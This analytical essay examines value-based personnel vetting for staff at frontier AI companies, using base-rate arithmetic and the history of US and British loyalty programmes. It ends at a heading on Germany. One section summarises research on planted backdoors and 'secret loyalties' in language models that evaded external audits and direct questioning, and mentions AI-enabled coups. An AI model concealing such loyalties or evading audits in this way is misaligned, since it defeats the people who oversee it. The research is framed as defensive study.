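# Vetting People for Their Values When They Control Powerful Technology

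## What it means to vet values rather than conduct

Personnel vetting is how an organisation decides whether it can trust a person with access to something dangerous or valuable. Governments vet people who handle state secrets, armed forces vet crews who look after nuclear weapons, and laboratories vet scientists who work with lethal pathogens. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, face a similar problem because one employee with the right access could copy a model, corrupt it or use it for their own ends.

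Such an employee is an insider, a person with authorised access who could use it to do harm, on purpose or not. Some specialists use the word only for people who have already betrayed trust, as Martin and Mercer (2025) do in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*. The wider sense suits vetting better, because the person being vetted has usually not betrayed anyone.

Conduct-based vetting assesses people on recorded acts, such as crimes, lies on forms and broken security rules, while value-based vetting assesses their beliefs, loyalties, motives or character. Value-based vetting has a contested history. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, citing his character and associations. It is still used today, and the AI company Anthropic puts applicants through a culture interview. The main question for frontier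 AI is whether any value-based screening of staff is both effective and defensible.

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes up to six steps in the US federal system. An agency makes a conditional job offer, the applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the agency runs initial database checks. An investigator then collects records and, for the more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. A trained official, the adjudicator, reads the file and grants or denies access. Those who pass enter continuous vetting, which combines automated checks with compulsory self-reporting and is replacing the old review every five to ten years. The automated checks cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and anything else the agency needs. None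 of the listed categories is a belief, and values are considered mainly at adjudication, when the adjudicator forms a view of the person.

### Four things a vetter can look at

Suppose an engineer who trains AI models believes that no government should control advanced AI. Her brother works for a ministry abroad. She owes more than she earns in a year, and a previous employer reprimanded her for copying work files to a personal laptop.

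Her belief is a value, a category that also includes allegiance to a country, commitment to an organisation's mission, and character. Her brother is a tie. He may never ask her for anything, and she may detest his government, but someone could use him to reach her. The debt is a vulnerability because it could tempt her to act for money or give a recruiter an opening, whatever she believes. The reprimand is conduct. A vetter can confirm the brother, the debt and the reprimand from records, but for the belief must rely on her word and that of people who have heard her talk.

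Values include loyalty, which is to someone or something, and character, which is not directed at anything in particular. Martin and Mercer use a model of trustworthiness with four dimensions: benign intentions towards you or your organisation, integrity, competence and consistency. Benign intentions are close to loyalty, and integrity is character. A person can have plenty of integrity but no particular goodwill towards an employer, in which case their integrity does not protect the employer.

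### The US guidelines, sorted

The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4, are the common criteria that US agencies apply to people who need classified information or hold sensitive posts. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, acting in a particular role.) The directive has thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, with no grouping. Going by the main concern written into each, they sort roughly like this:

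| What the adjudicator looks at | Guidelines | The worry |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A Allegiance to the United States; C Foreign Preference | The person would put another country or a violent cause first |
| Ties | B Foreign Influence; L Outside Activities | Relatives, property or a second employer pull the person two ways |
| Vulnerabilities | D Sexual Behavior; F Financial Considerations; G Alcohol Consumption; I Psychological Conditions | Blackmail, need of money, impaired judgement |
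| Conduct | E Personal Conduct; H Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse; J Criminal Conduct; K Handling Protected Information; M Use of Information Technology | Lies to investigators, crimes, broken rules |

Only two of the thirteen guidelines name a value outright, and even those rely mostly on acts as evidence. Guideline A reads: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." The indicators include support for sabotage, espionage or terrorism against the United States. They also include "association or sympathy" with people who attempt such things, and sympathy is a belief that requires no act.

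Several guidelines fit more than one category. Debt counts both as a vulnerability, since an overextended person may need money badly, and as a sign of poor self-control. SEAD 4 makes this second kind of judgment, about character, throughout, and ten of its thirteen statements of concern (all but A, B and L) expressly put the person's trustworthiness at issue. A drink-driving arrest, for example, matters mainly for what it suggests about the driver's character. The table therefore understates how much SEAD 4 assesses values, because investigators collect mainly evidence of conduct and circumstances, and adjudicators then infer character from it.

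The inference is called the whole-person concept. The adjudicator weighs all reliable information in the file, favourable and unfavourable, and considers how serious and recent each act was, the person's age and motive at the time, whether anyone pressured them, and how likely the act is to happen again. The adjudicator doesn't calculate a score, and the Security Executive Agent calls the result an "overall common sense judgment". Concerns under a single guideline can disqualify an applicant, and so can a pattern in which no single item would have been enough. Guideline E also lets the adjudicator consider adverse information that no other guideline covers, if it and the rest of the file together suggest that the person is untrustworthy. Outcomes between approval and denial include access with a warning and access with extra monitoring and regular financial statements. The adjudicator resolves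 any remaining doubt against the applicant.

Vetting values rather than conduct lets an adjudicator forgive a stupid act someone committed at nineteen, but it also lets the adjudicator refuse somebody on an impression that would be hard to put into a rule.

US policy documents differ on how much weight values should carry. The introduction to SEAD 4 states that no amount of oversight can replace a person's integrity. The government's *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* describes a 2022 set of adjudicative principles as basing trust on a person's "conduct and perceived indications of vulnerabilities", with no mention of loyalty.

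### Why a clean record is not enough

Conduct is easier to check and fairer to judge than values. The usual reason for vetting values as well is that people who betray a trust for the first time have no record of betrayal. Everyone who reaches a sensitive post has already passed the conduct check, so that check can't show which of them might do so.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for enhanced vetting and clearances. It cites a former Google engineer, convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, as a sign that conventional background checks may be insufficient. The case supports that concern better than it supports the call for more vetting. It shows that a thief got through, but not that a closer look at the engineer's loyalties before hiring would have found anything.

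Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned after joining, rather than arriving with hostile intentions. *Understanding insider threats*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, describes the same pattern. It draws on a study of insider acts, some of them by employees who had no malicious intent on joining and whose loyalties changed later. An entry check on values therefore has much the same weakness as an entry check on records, because for many of these people there may have been nothing to find when they joined. Vetting for values avoids this problem only if those who will turn share some lasting trait that is visible early, or if the vetter keeps checking after they join. Martin and Mercer give little encouragement on the first possibility, writing that practitioners are still struggling to identify valid and reliable predictors of emerging insider risk.

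Checking people's ties and vulnerabilities doesn't fill the gap either. In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an older essay for US security staff, Heuer estimated that about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over twenty years had volunteered, or had joined through a close American friend who had volunteered. Foreign services took the initiative in a comparatively small minority of cases. The figure covers only spies who got caught, and debt may well have pushed some of the volunteers. Still, people can volunteer without being blackmailed or having relatives abroad, which gives vetters a reason to want to know what a person cares about.

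### Values at second hand

Values are hard to observe. Asking applicants about them works worst on the people vetters most need to catch, since someone who means harm can guess the right answer as well as anyone. Friends and former colleagues can report only what they have seen, which may be years out of date. So vetters use a proxy, an observable trait such as nationality or party membership that stands in for the value they can't see. A proxy can produce both false positives, trustworthy people who have the trait, and false negatives, harmful people who lack it.

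SEAD 4 shows how hard it is to keep proxies out of vetting. The directive forbids discrimination based on national origin, and a second citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. But under Guideline B, adjudicators are to consider which country a foreign contact lives in and whether that country is known for targeting Americans to obtain secrets. When an applicant was born in such a country and their parents still live there, it is hard to separate the applicant's ties from their national origin.

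A defender of Guideline B can reasonably reply that a foreign intelligence service can threaten an employee's parent, which puts even a loyal employee under pressure. This suggests a way to distinguish concern about pressure from doubt about loyalty. An employer can address pressure without excluding the employee, by having employees report approaches and limiting what any one person can hand over. Those measures don't resolve doubts about loyalty, so a vetter who has them will want to refuse. The same fact in a file can support either concern, and the applicant may never learn which one the adjudicator acted on.

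### What an insider at an AI company could do, and loyal to whom?

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms an insider could do with a company's internal models into theft of model weights, sabotage of AI research, and catastrophic misuse such as weapons development or large cyberattacks. Staff often have access to the strongest models weeks or months before the public does, sometimes in versions without the usual safety filters. Hidden changes to a model, the use of a model to seize power, and leaks need separate treatment because they involve different loyalties. An insider may owe loyalty to the state, the employer, the public or the law, and these loyalties can conflict.

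Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Screening for national allegiance is designed to catch an engineer who would pass the weights to a foreign government, which would wrong both their employer and the state. Another engineer might publish the weights because they believe powerful AI should belong to everybody. That person could have no foreign ties, no debts and a sincere belief in serving the public.

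Even junior employees can sabotage an AI model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press allegation that an intern sabotaged model training by altering code. Someone might do this because they hold a grudge, because a foreign party is paying them, or because they believe the model is too dangerous to finish. The last motive is awkward for companies that hire for commitment to a safety mission, because an employee who takes the dangers of AI very seriously may be especially likely to act against the employer if it seems to have stopped doing so.

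Hidden changes are a subtler form of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors, where a trigger phrase or context causes harmful behaviour, from secret loyalties, where a model works for someone's interests across many situations with no trigger. An outsider can plant poisoned text on the public internet and hope that a company trains on it, but poisoning the private data used late in training mostly requires inside access. Such changes are hard to find afterwards. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained narrow secret loyalties into versions of the open model Qwen-2.5. Auditors who could only test the models from outside, with realistic levels of access, failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones, and direct questioning never worked. When checks on the finished model are weak, its safety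 depends more on the people who train it.

Loyalty to an employer becomes dangerous when the employer's leaders want to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Screening staff for loyalty to the company does nothing to stop a chief executive who is planning a coup, and it may supply willing helpers. Screening for loyalty to the law would protect better, and so would using a vetter whom the executives don't employ. SEAD 4 has a similar gap, since it doesn't cover the President, the Vice President, members of Congress or federal judges. Elections and Senate confirmation are supposed to vet those officials instead,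 but the head of an AI company faces neither.

People disagree most about leaks. Passing research methods to a rival plainly damages the company and perhaps the state, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* recommends more intensive personnel security to protect the most closely guarded methods. But an employee who tells a regulator about a concealed danger may be loyal to the public and the law, even though a manager may call it disloyalty. Officials have foreseen that vetting could be used against such employees. The *Personnel Vetting Policy Index* includes a 2022 directive on appeals by people who say that a clearance decision was retaliation for whistleblowing.

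### Two tests for a screen

A screen is *effective* if it lowers expected harm more than the alternatives would at the same cost. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. Delaney and colleagues treat harm as requiring means, motive and opportunity, and they place vetting under motive. If the three are independent, halving the share of staff with a motive reduces expected harm as much as halving the opportunities. A values interview therefore competes for money with giving fewer people access and with a two-person rule, under which a dangerous action needs two authorised people acting together. The good engineers a screen turns away also count against it. Delaney and colleagues judge that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are so difficult to catch.

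A screen is *defensible* if it is relevant to the job, proportionate to the harm the job makes possible, open to challenge, and lawful. A screen that prevents harm can still fail this test. For example, refusing every applicant with family in a rival state might someday prevent a theft, but it would be disproportionate for nearly everyone it kept out.

Openness to challenge is the hardest standard for value-based vetting to meet. SEAD 4 itself creates no right of review, but an earlier executive order provides proceedings for people whom an agency refuses. How useful those proceedings are depends on the charge. An employee accused of mishandling files can ask for the date and the access log, but one found to sympathize with the wrong people may have no event to dispute.

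## The arithmetic and incentives of screening for rare disloyalty

Very few people with access to dangerous technology ever try to misuse it. This makes screening hard, because even a good test will flag more trustworthy people than harmful ones.

Suppose an AI company has 3,000 staff, three of whom would do serious harm if they got the chance. The company gives everyone a values test that catches 80% of harmful people and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, the test flags 2.4 of the three, along with about 300 of the other 2,997. Only 0.8% of the roughly 302 people flagged are harmful.

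### How much a flag tells the vetter

The 0.8% comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let π be the base rate (here 0.001), s the share of harmful people the test flags (0.8) and q the share of sound people it flags (0.1). Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.0008}{0.0008 + 0.0999} \approx 0.8\%$$

A flag raises the chance that someone is harmful about eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 4,500. But the flagged list still has 125 sound people for every harmful one. Each row of the table changes one part of the example, except the last, where the company demands stronger evidence before flagging anyone, which changes both error rates.

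| Change to the example | People flagged | Harmful people among them | Flags that are right | Sound people flagged per harmful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in 10 staff is harmful | 510 | 240 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 is harmful | 321 | 24 | 7.5% | 12 |
| 1 in 10,000 is harmful | 300 | 0.24 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| Test catches every harmful person | 303 | 3 | 1.0% | 100 |
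| Test wrongly flags only 1% | 32 | 2.4 | 7.4% | 12 |
| Test catches 20% and wrongly flags 0.4% | 13 | 0.6 | 4.8% | 20 |

Cutting the false flags improves the list far more than catching every harmful person, which barely changes it. The base rate matters even more. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the US government, found the same when it varied accuracy, threshold and base rate in turn. It added that the base rate depends on the offence, and is probably far higher for careless disclosure of secrets than for espionage. Of the people flagged by a check for mishandled files, a much larger share should therefore be real offenders than with an equally accurate check for future traitors. Sageman's *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021) puts the number of new global jihadists in the West at about three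 per 100 million people a year. Applied to that population, the company's test would flag some four million sound people for each jihadist it caught.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on tools that predict whether defendants will commit violence before trial, rearranges Bayes' rule to work out how good a test must be for a flag to be right half the time. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio, s divided by q, would have to be 999, compared with 8 in the example. To reach 999, a test that caught 80% of harmful people could wrongly flag only two or three of the company's sound employees. Pollanen puts the ratio for existing pretrial tools at between 2 and 6. Rescaling the scores, for example by turning an interviewer's impression into a mark out of ten, doesn't help because it leaves people in the same order.

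Pollanen also proves that flags are less reliable for a group whose sound members have more risk markers on file, even if the group is no more dangerous than any other. Suppose the company's test counts foreign contacts as a risk marker, and so wrongly flags 30% of sound staff who have family abroad. Among all staff with family abroad, 0.3% of flags would then be correct.

The company could test the flagged people again. A second test with the same error rates, independent of the first, would cut the 302 people to about 32, of whom 1.9 would be harmful. A third test would leave four or five people, one in three of them harmful, but by then the company would have missed half the harmful people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same pattern in surveillance systems that require more and more matching indicators. Independence is also hard to get, because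 an applicant who fooled one interviewer will probably fool a colleague who asks the same questions.

The low base rate is also a problem when monitoring conduct. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reported that most machine-learning systems for detecting intrusions still had a false alarm rate of around one in a hundred. A company logs far more events than it has employees, so this can mean thousands of false alarms a day, and people stop checking them. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe how an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee in 2012. A new detection system there had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of them. Still, a false alarm about conduct is usually easier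 to clear up than one about values, because there is a log to check.

Theory can show how the errors trade off, but not what the real error rates are, and an employer will struggle to measure them. The false positive rate is easier to measure because nearly everyone is trustworthy, so it is close to the share of staff flagged. The catch rate is nearly impossible to measure. Suppose the company somehow learned who its three harmful people were, and the test had flagged two of them. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate would run from about 9% to 99%. In practice the company wouldn't learn even that much, because the people it rejects never get the chance to do harm.

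The invented rates are probably generous. The Defense Science Board's *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012), written for the Pentagon after the Fort Hood shooting, used a hypothetical test that caught 80% and wrongly flagged 16%. It stated that no real instrument for predicting targeted violence came close to that. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect disloyalty to be easier to predict than violence, though it might be.

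### Is one catastrophe worth 125 careers?

A defender of screening can accept all of this and still want the screen. Losing a sound engineer is a bounded cost, whereas the theft or sabotage of a frontier model might do enormous damage. Let H be the harm the company prevents by excluding one harmful person, and C the cost of excluding one sound person. Leaving aside the cost of running the test, the screen pays when

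$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{q(1-\pi)}{s\pi} \approx 125$$

If each wrongful exclusion costs the company and the engineer a combined million dollars, a screen with a 0.8% hit rate is worth its cost when the average harmful person would have done more than 125 million dollars of damage. An engineered pandemic would do far more damage than that. Critics of screening who point only to the low hit rate haven't answered this argument.

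The National Research Council notes that C is much lower before hiring than after, because a replacement would have to relearn what an employee has learned on the job. The same test could therefore be worth giving to applicants but not worth repeating every year on employees. H, the harm done by an undetected spy, is the hardest figure to estimate. Of 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994, many were low-level people who needed money and naively tried to sell a few secrets, and 38% of the spies caught since 1978 were on their first attempt. H is an average over people like these as well as the rare spy who does enormous damage, so using the worst case for H overstates the benefit of screening.

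A bigger problem is that this standard is too easy to meet. If the company dropped the test, dismissed a tenth of its staff at random and left their posts empty, it would lose about 300 sound people and, on average, 0.3 harmful ones, a ratio of 999 to 1. Random dismissal would therefore meet the standard if preventing one catastrophe is worth more than 999 careers. Nobody would do this, because the whole benefit comes from having fewer people with access, and the company could achieve that by removing people's access without dismissing them.

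### Cheaper ways to reduce the same harm

Suppose only 100 of the 3,000 staff need to be able to copy the model weights. If harmful people are spread evenly among the staff, limiting access to those 100 cuts the expected number of harmful people who could steal the weights from 3 to 0.1. That is a 97% reduction, compared with 80% for the screen, and nobody loses their job. *AI Security Priorities* notes that RAND's work on securing model weights lists reducing the number of people with access as a priority.

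Disloyal insiders won't be spread evenly, since a spy will try for one of the hundred posts, and some will steal a colleague's credentials. Restricting access also slows research, but if only the hundred are later screened, the test would wrongly flag about ten loyal people instead of 300. The National Research Council pointed out, about an FBI proposal to test fewer people, that this lowers the number of false positives but doesn't make any single flag more reliable. A flag would be more reliable only if the base rate of disloyalty were higher among people seeking those posts, as it may well be.

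Other controls also weaken the case for the screen. If access limits and logging already stop nine in ten attempts, removing a harmful person prevents a tenth as much harm, and the break-even ratio rises from 125 to 1,250.

The best argument for screening is that many of these controls don't work yet. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading AI developers admit they can't defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a state intelligence service. That is a fair reason to screen in the meantime, provided the company keeps up its other precautions. The National Research Council warns that trust in a screen can lead an organisation to loosen them. The screen in the example misses a fifth of the harmful people, so if looser precautions made each of them five times as likely to succeed, the risk would be as high as it was without the screen.

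### Two people, and what they have in common

With a two-person rule, a company can employ a harmful person and still be safe as long as that person's partner isn't harmful. If each employee is harmful with probability 0.001, independently of the other, both members of a pair are harmful one time in a million.

Independence is a strong assumption. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, warn that managers who add a backup component often overrate the benefit, because components rarely fail independently. The backup still helps in general, just by less than they think. For two people who are each harmful with probability p,

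$$P(\text{both harmful}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between them. It is 0 when one person's intentions tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always match. The second term is the covariance, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives a short proof that it adds to the joint failure of any two redundant parts. With p at 0.001 and ρ at 0.1, the chance that both are harmful is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 100 times higher than under independence.

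Even then, the rule would stop about 90% of harmful employees, more than the screen catches, because a harmful employee's partner is also harmful only about 10% of the time. That assumes the partner checks each request, but people who approve each other's requests all day may stop reading them. Outsiders can also defeat the rule by force. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers were needed to open the vault. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families, which no test of the managers' values could have prevented.

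Hiring for one shared ideology could produce a correlation of this size. Suppose a company hires only people with the same strong conviction about AI safety, none of whom would sabotage a model in ordinary times. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the leadership does something the staff see as a betrayal of that conviction, in which case each employee would independently have a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a saboteur. Any one employee's chance of becoming a saboteur is still 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that any two employees would both become saboteurs is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which gives a correlation of almost exactly 0.1. After such a betrayal, the company would have about 300 willing saboteurs, and a test given the year before might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

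In this example, requiring a third person cuts the risk only tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if the people were independent. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule, according to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004).

A shared ideology might also make each employee more trustworthy but pairs of employees less safe. If it halved the chance that any one employee is harmful but raised the correlation between employees from 0 to 0.1, the chance that both members of a pair are harmful would rise about fiftyfold.

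Bunn and Sagan describe how two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984, months after her government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple. One was a long-standing favourite and the other had only recently joined the guard.

Shared convictions could also make collusion less likely. Colleagues who share a conviction may watch for breaches of it, and someone who cares about AI safety would probably refuse to help a partner sell the weights. Among safety-minded staff, the correlation might therefore be high for sabotage and low for theft. The size of either correlation in practice is unknown. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes, but a correlation can't be calculated from that share. In the meantime, a company can pick the two people from different teams and not let them choose each other, which takes little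 effort and requires no judgement about anyone's beliefs.

### Applicants who know what the test is for

So far the three harmful employees have behaved like faulty parts, with a fixed chance of failing inspection. Real ones prepare for it.

Telling an interviewer that you believe in the company's mission takes no effort, whether you are a spy or a believer. Economists call this cheap talk, and a listener should learn little from it when the speaker has a reason to mislead. A costly signal is something a sincere person can do more easily than a pretender, such as spending years in badly paid safety work before the field was fashionable. It separates the two only if the job is worth the sacrifice to the sincere applicant but not to the pretender.

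That condition often fails for the most dangerous applicants. A large pay cut would deter people who came for the money, but not a spy whose government makes up the difference or a zealot who would pay to have the job.

Coaching damages a test more than the test's average accuracy suggests. Suppose the three harmful people learn the right answers, and their chance of being flagged drops from 80% to 10%, the same as everyone else's. A flagged employee is then just as likely to be harmful as the average employee. If the chance drops to 2%, a flagged employee is only one-fifth as likely to be harmful as the average one.

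This can happen in a values interview because many of the people it flags are candid. An engineer who admits to doubts about the mission, or says she would go to a regulator if the company lied about a danger, gives the interviewer a reason to reject her, while a spy gives none. If the company rejects candid doubters, later applicants will hear about it and hide their own doubts, so the interview will reveal less about sound people as well.

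The example also leaves out people who become disloyal after joining, as most known insiders did. PERSEREC, a US defence research centre, has studied screening based on the critical pathway model. In this model, personal predispositions lead to harm only when combined with stress, concerning behaviour and weaknesses in the organisation. Stress and concerning behaviour often come after hiring, and the company depends on someone to report them.

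Strict vetting can discourage employees from reporting their own problems. Suppose half of those who report a serious debt lose their access, as does everyone caught hiding one. A self-interested employee in debt will then report it only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. Punishing disclosure more harshly raises that threshold, so a company that tightens its rules may learn less about its staff. It could lower the threshold by promising temporary work elsewhere at the same pay and a way to regain access. This would matter most for trustworthy employees in trouble, whom a foreign intelligence service might otherwise reach first. Reliability programmes for nuclear and biological work have records of how much staff hide.

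Colleagues have similar reasons to stay quiet. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or co-worker, and the organisation had ignored the signs. That figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage. If a third of harmless employees also worry somebody at some point, the likelihood ratio is about 3, and an employee in the example company who worries a colleague has a 0.3% chance of being harmful.

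### What a screen can do without catching anyone

A screen might prevent harm without identifying anyone, because some people who would have misused their access may not apply if they expect scrutiny. If it deterred half of the harmful applicants, the example company would start with 1.5 harmful people instead of three.

The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably did deter some people, but noted how little research there was on what produces or weakens the effect. It expected deterrence to work better when people are unsure how strict the test is, and to fade if everyone knows that nobody fails. For deterrence to work, failing must also have a consequence that people want to avoid. An applicant who fails a company's values interview doesn't get the job, which may be enough to discourage an opportunist but not an intelligence service, which can send somebody else.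 If a service sends five applicants and the test has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one gets in is 67%.

Applicants also learn from a values interview what kind of place they would be joining. People who find the mission silly may go elsewhere, and people who share it may accept lower pay. This sorting works even if the interviewer can't tell sincere answers from rehearsed ones, and a job advertisement can achieve some of it. However, it attracts zealots as well as committed people, and it brings in people with the same convictions, which raises the correlation between the two people in a two-person rule. Some sound people will also stay away for fear of being wrongly flagged.

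When the screen deters harmful people, a larger share of its flags are false. With 1.5 harmful people in the company, the test flags about 250 sound employees for each harmful one it catches, twice as many as before. A company that values its screen mainly for deterrence and attraction therefore has little reason to reject everyone it flags. It could set a lenient threshold, as in the last row of the table, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate further. A pass would then offer little reassurance, because it would lower the chance that someone is harmful only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

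## What loyalty and ideology programmes recorded

Governments have screened large workforces for disloyalty, some of them with millions of people. The evidence is observational, because officials counted the people they checked and removed but kept no comparison group, and they couldn't learn what the people they rejected would have done. The records give removal rates and, for some programmes, the number of spies the screening itself found.

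### The American loyalty boards

President Truman created the first general loyalty programme for US civil servants in March 1947, with Executive Order 9835. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* describes him as reluctant at first, because he feared for employees' civil liberties. Then fear of communism grew, and the Republicans won Congress in the 1946 elections. According to *Loyalty-Security Programs*, Truman also hoped to prevent harsher action by Congress. Politics therefore influenced the size of the programme at least as much as any estimate of how many employees were disloyal.

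In the preamble to *Executive Order 9835* (1947, reproduced by Teaching American History), Truman accepted that the loyalty of "by far the overwhelming majority" of government employees was beyond question, but declared that the presence of any disloyal person was a threat to democracy. Taken literally, the aim of removing every disloyal person puts no limit on how many loyal people a board may remove to achieve it.

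Every department set up a loyalty board. *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees* describes how the boards relied on FBI investigations and on the Attorney General's list of "totalitarian, fascist, communist, or subversive" organisations. Membership of a listed group, or "sympathetic association" with one, counted against an employee. If a board found reasonable grounds to doubt someone's loyalty, the department dismissed them. They could appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board, but often couldn't find out who had informed on them. The programme covered all civilian employees, whether or not they handled secrets. Separate programmes covered the armed forces, defence contractors' staff and maritime workers.

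In April 1951 Truman changed the test for dismissal from reasonable grounds to believe an employee was disloyal to "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty, which in effect moved the burden of proof onto the employee, according to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*. Boards then reopened the cases of people they had already cleared. The lower threshold made boards more likely to dismiss loyal employees as well as disloyal ones.

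By a commonly quoted count, loyalty investigations from March 1947 to December 1952 covered 6.6 million people, led to about 500 dismissals for questionable loyalty, and uncovered no espionage. Other tallies differ, partly because some include rejected applicants. For most of the 6.6 million, the investigation was only a check of their name against files. On these figures, the boards dismissed about one person in 13,000, far fewer than the one in ten whom the imaginary AI company's test flagged. They also missed at least one probable Soviet source. The Loyalty Review Board cleared William Remington, an economist whom a former Soviet courier had named, and a jury later convicted him of perjury for denying that he had given her documents.

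### From disloyalty to "security risk"

President Eisenhower thought Truman's programme was too complacent about people who were loyal but unreliable, a group in which he included alcoholics and homosexuals. His Executive Order 10450 of April 1953 replaced loyalty with security as the main concern and moved the decision from loyalty boards to the head of each agency. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's copy, *EO 10450*, the agency head was to dismiss a suspended employee whenever he judged it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the national security". The agency couldn't simply rehire that person later, and the same restriction applied to people removed under Truman's order.

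Under Eisenhower's broader standard, an agency head could remove someone without calling them disloyal. This widened the programme, because almost any weakness of character can look like a security risk. Between 1947 and 1956 the government dismissed about 2,700 employees, and another 12,000 resigned because of the inquiries. There were about 500 dismissals up to the end of 1952, which suggests that most came under Eisenhower's standard, although the two counts may not use the same definitions.

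There were more than four resignations for every dismissal, and they are very hard to interpret. Some of the 12,000 people who resigned may have been Soviet sources who left before anyone looked closely. Others were presumably loyal people who couldn't afford a lawyer, or who had a secret unrelated to espionage. Officials also had a reason to inflate the figures. In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new standards. Critics soon found that many of them had left for ordinary reasons, some without knowing that their files contained anything adverse.

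Gay employees suffered most from the change. Eisenhower's order listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for removal, and officials justified this mainly by citing the risk of blackmail. The State Department had already been dismissing gay staff for several years. It removed around 1,000 people for alleged homosexuality during the 1950s and 1960s, and estimates for the whole government run to several thousand.

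The evidence for the blackmail theory was very weak. A Senate committee that investigated in 1950 could not identify an American official whom a foreign power had blackmailed in this way. Its main example was an Austrian intelligence chief from before the First World War. The threat of exposure was powerful largely because people lost their jobs when they were exposed, so the policy created much of the vulnerability that its defenders cited. An employer could have removed that vulnerability by telling staff they would not lose their jobs for being gay. The Civil Service Commission dropped its general ban on employing gay people in 1975, and in 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from refusing a clearance solely because of sexual orientation.

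This failure differed from the one in the loyalty programme. Communist Party membership had some connection with espionage in the 1940s, but the government never showed one for homosexuality. It kept the rule for decades anyway, because dismissals could never prove it wrong. If a dismissed diplomat didn't turn out to be a spy, officials could say they had acted in time.

### Britain vetted fewer people

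In March 1948 Clement Attlee's government began what people soon called the purge procedure. It barred people from work vital to state security if they belonged to the Communist Party or a fascist organisation, or were associated with one closely enough to raise legitimate doubts about their reliability. A minister told the civil servant of the allegation, and the civil servant could put their case to three advisers from outside the department. The minister then made the decision and, where possible, moved anyone barred to work that wasn't secret.

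Over the following decades, ministers dismissed at most a few dozen civil servants under this procedure and transferred more. Britain's civil service was smaller than America's, but not by enough to explain the gap in dismissals. British ministers limited the rule to sensitive posts and preferred to change a person's access rather than dismiss them. A communist in a department with no secrets could usually stay there, whereas an American board could dismiss a clerk who had never seen a classified paper.

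The purge depended on the files of MI5, the domestic security service. Officials later called this negative vetting, because they checked only for a recorded reason to refuse someone, and anyone without a file passed. MI5 had repeatedly cleared the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who confessed in 1950 to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In 1951 two British diplomats, Guy Burgess and Donald Maclean, fled to Moscow. The United States, which could share or withhold its atomic secrets, pressed for stricter vetting.

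In 1952 Britain added positive vetting for the most sensitive posts. Candidates filled in a questionnaire and named referees, and an investigator interviewed people who knew them, looking for reasons to trust them as well as for adverse records. The government at first expected to vet only a small number of posts, but by the 1980s the system covered tens of thousands. The range of concerns also widened. A government review in 1956 told vetters to consider character defects such as drunkenness, and the security services treated homosexuality as a bar until 1991. The modern version, developed vetting, still includes a long interview about a person's private life.

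Positive vetting covers more than a file check, but it relies on the candidate's honesty and on referees the candidate chooses. Geoffrey Prime, a linguist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, passed it more than once while spying for the Soviet Union. One case can't show how often vetting misses spies, and nobody knows how many would-be spies the questionnaire deterred.

### Germany's test of constitutional loyalty

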